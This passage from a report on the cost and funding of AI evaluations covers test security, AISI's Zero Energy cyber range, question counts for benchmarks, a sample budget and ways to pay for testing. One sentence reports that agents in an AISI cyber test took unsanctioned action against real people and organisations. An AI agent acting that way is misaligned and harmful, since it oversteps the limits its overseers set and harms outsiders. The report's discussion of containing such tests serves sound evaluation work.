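Some precautions cost almost nothing, such as requiring FrontierMath's Tier 4 authors to discuss the project only through the messaging app Signal. Others, such as enclaves, mainly take up staff time. An enclave's computing overhead of under 5% would add at most about 13 cents to the $2.50 hourly price of an H100 chip, while a week's work by one of AISI's best-paid specialists costs about £2,800.

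Tests of dangerous abilities also have to keep the model contained. In October 2026, AISI described changes to its test security after agents in one of its routine cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI has about 100 staff and pays those below senior level up to £145,000 a year. Many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. One specialist earning £145,000 a year would cost about $81,000 over that time, or 12 times the estimated cost of all 23 successful runs. Building Zero Energy probably cost much more, since AISI worked with a security company and had the National Cyber Security Centre review the design.

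Both models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI tested them on it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". AISI can still use the network to identify weaker models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt. To find out whether the next model is better than GPT-6.2 Astra at breaking in, AISI will need a harder test or a finer measure, such as the time or money a model needs.

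Faulty questions also need replacing or correcting. Replacing the 12 problems that Epoch AI removed from FrontierMath would cost between $54,000 and $57,500 at the original rates, nearly all of it for Tier 4. Correcting the other 135 faulty problems took specialists' time.

### How many questions to buy

Suppose an evaluator wants to distinguish a model that gets 70% of questions right from one that gets 75%. If each model answers its own random sample of n questions, the standard error of the difference is

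√((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25)/n) = √(0.3975/n)

For the 95% interval around a 5-point difference to exclude zero, 1.96 standard errors must be less than 5 points. This takes about 610 questions per model, or 1,220 in total if the two models are tested on different questions.

Giving both models the same questions halves the number to write, and usually reduces the error as well. Let d be the share of questions that exactly one model gets right. The standard error is then

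√((d − 0.05²)/n)

If the models' errors were independent, d would be 0.40 and the evaluator would still need about 610 questions. But models tend to fail on the same questions, so d is usually lower. If the better model alone is right on 12.5% of questions and the weaker model alone is right on 7.5%, d is 0.20 and about 300 questions are enough.

Even so, a test this size would often miss a real difference. If the true gap is 5 points, the measured gap will be smaller than that about half the time, and the interval will then usually include zero. To detect the gap 80% of the time, the evaluator must replace 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which roughly doubles the number of questions. The test would then need about 1,250 questions per model with independent samples, or 620 shared questions if d is 0.20. To detect the gap 90% of the time with the same d, it would need about 830 shared questions.

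### An example budget

The table shows the cost of a test with 620 shared questions. Each year, the evaluator replaces half of the questions and tests 20 models, with eight attempts per question.

| Item | Assumption | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | $1,000 per question, the top advertised rate for FrontierMath | $620,000 | $310,000 |
| Reviewing | One specialist solves each question for $150 | $93,000 | $47,000 |
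| Human baseline | 40 people at $150 each, plus $10,000 in prizes | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Running models | $1.84 per attempt, HAL's average | $183,000 | $183,000 |
| Staff | Two people at $200,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Total | | $1,312,000 | $956,000 |

The budget leaves out offices, legal advice and employers' costs such as pensions. Replacing every question each year would keep the annual cost at about $1.3 million. At FrontierMath's Tier 4 rate, the first set of questions alone would cost $4.65 million.

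Running the models accounts for about a seventh of the first year's total, but this share depends heavily on the task. If each attempt cost $168, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, one attempt per task by 20 models would cost about $2.1 million. Evaluators therefore tend to use few tasks when each one is long. Repeated runs on one network can show that a model can break into it, but they provide little evidence of how often it would succeed against other networks.

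### Who can pay

Governments can pay for tests that no customer would buy. Britain has put £360 million into AISI, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Money and early access let AISI work quickly. The New York Times reports that AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. But AISI concentrates on severe risks and keeps much of its research private, so its work is of limited use to someone choosing a model for an office.

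NIST's AI Technology Evaluation covers more ordinary tasks, but it started small. NIST will test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, so a developer cannot count on having a score by its release date. Public funding can last for years, though a new government may have other priorities.

Philanthropy can support work with no obvious buyer, and it has kept some projects going for years. OpenMined says a multi-year commitment from the funder Coefficient Giving helped it take its secure testing software from early prototypes to the Gemini pilot. But small nonprofits still have to choose which models to test. ARC Prize, which relies on donations, says it cannot verify every submission because of cost, team capacity and the need to limit exposure of its hidden tasks.

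HAL has stopped adding new models. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and Princeton, and OpenAI and Google gave API credits for testing their own models. Princeton University says the team paused to work on measuring reliability, and does not mention a shortage of money. Hugging Face points out that this work is expensive because it requires repeated runs. The pause has made HAL less useful for choosing a current model, because the best results on its front page come from models released in 2025.

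Income from developers' fees would rise with the number of models tested. In the example budget, a charge of about $48,000 per model would cover the costs of each later year. Developers want scores when they launch a product, so they would probably pay for fast results. A university group that gives its model away might not be able to pay, and its model would then be missing from the ranking. The income is also uncertain, because a developer unhappy with its score could take its next model elsewhere. That possibility adds to the conflicts of interest sponsorship already creates.

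An evaluator could avoid relying on developers by selling results to the people who use AI. This could suit a company such as Vals AI, which describes businesses that are under pressure to spend on AI but cannot measure what they gain from it. Such customers would want prompt results for new models, but mainly on tasks they would pay a model to do. Vals AI also builds some tests for the public good, including one on questions about American food benefits. An evaluator funded by sales has to keep some results from the public, at least for a while, or customers would have little reason to pay.

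A shared fund would collect money from several developers, governments or donors, and an independent board would decide how to spend it. Britain's Alignment Project has raised £27 million this way from a coalition of partners, according to AISI, although it funds alignment research, not tests. Ten developers could cover each later year of the example budget for about $96,000 each. That is about 0.08% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets ARC Prize's requirement of $10 million a month in revenue.

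The board could include models whose developers pay nothing. It could also avoid some duplicate spending, since Hugging Face notes that a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same model on the same test. Several funders would probably take longer than one to decide what to test. If one of ten equal contributors left, the fund would lose a tenth of its income, while a test with a single sponsor would lose all of its funding if that sponsor left. The fund would still be vulnerable if contributions were voluntary, because several companies that disliked their scores could stop paying at the same time.
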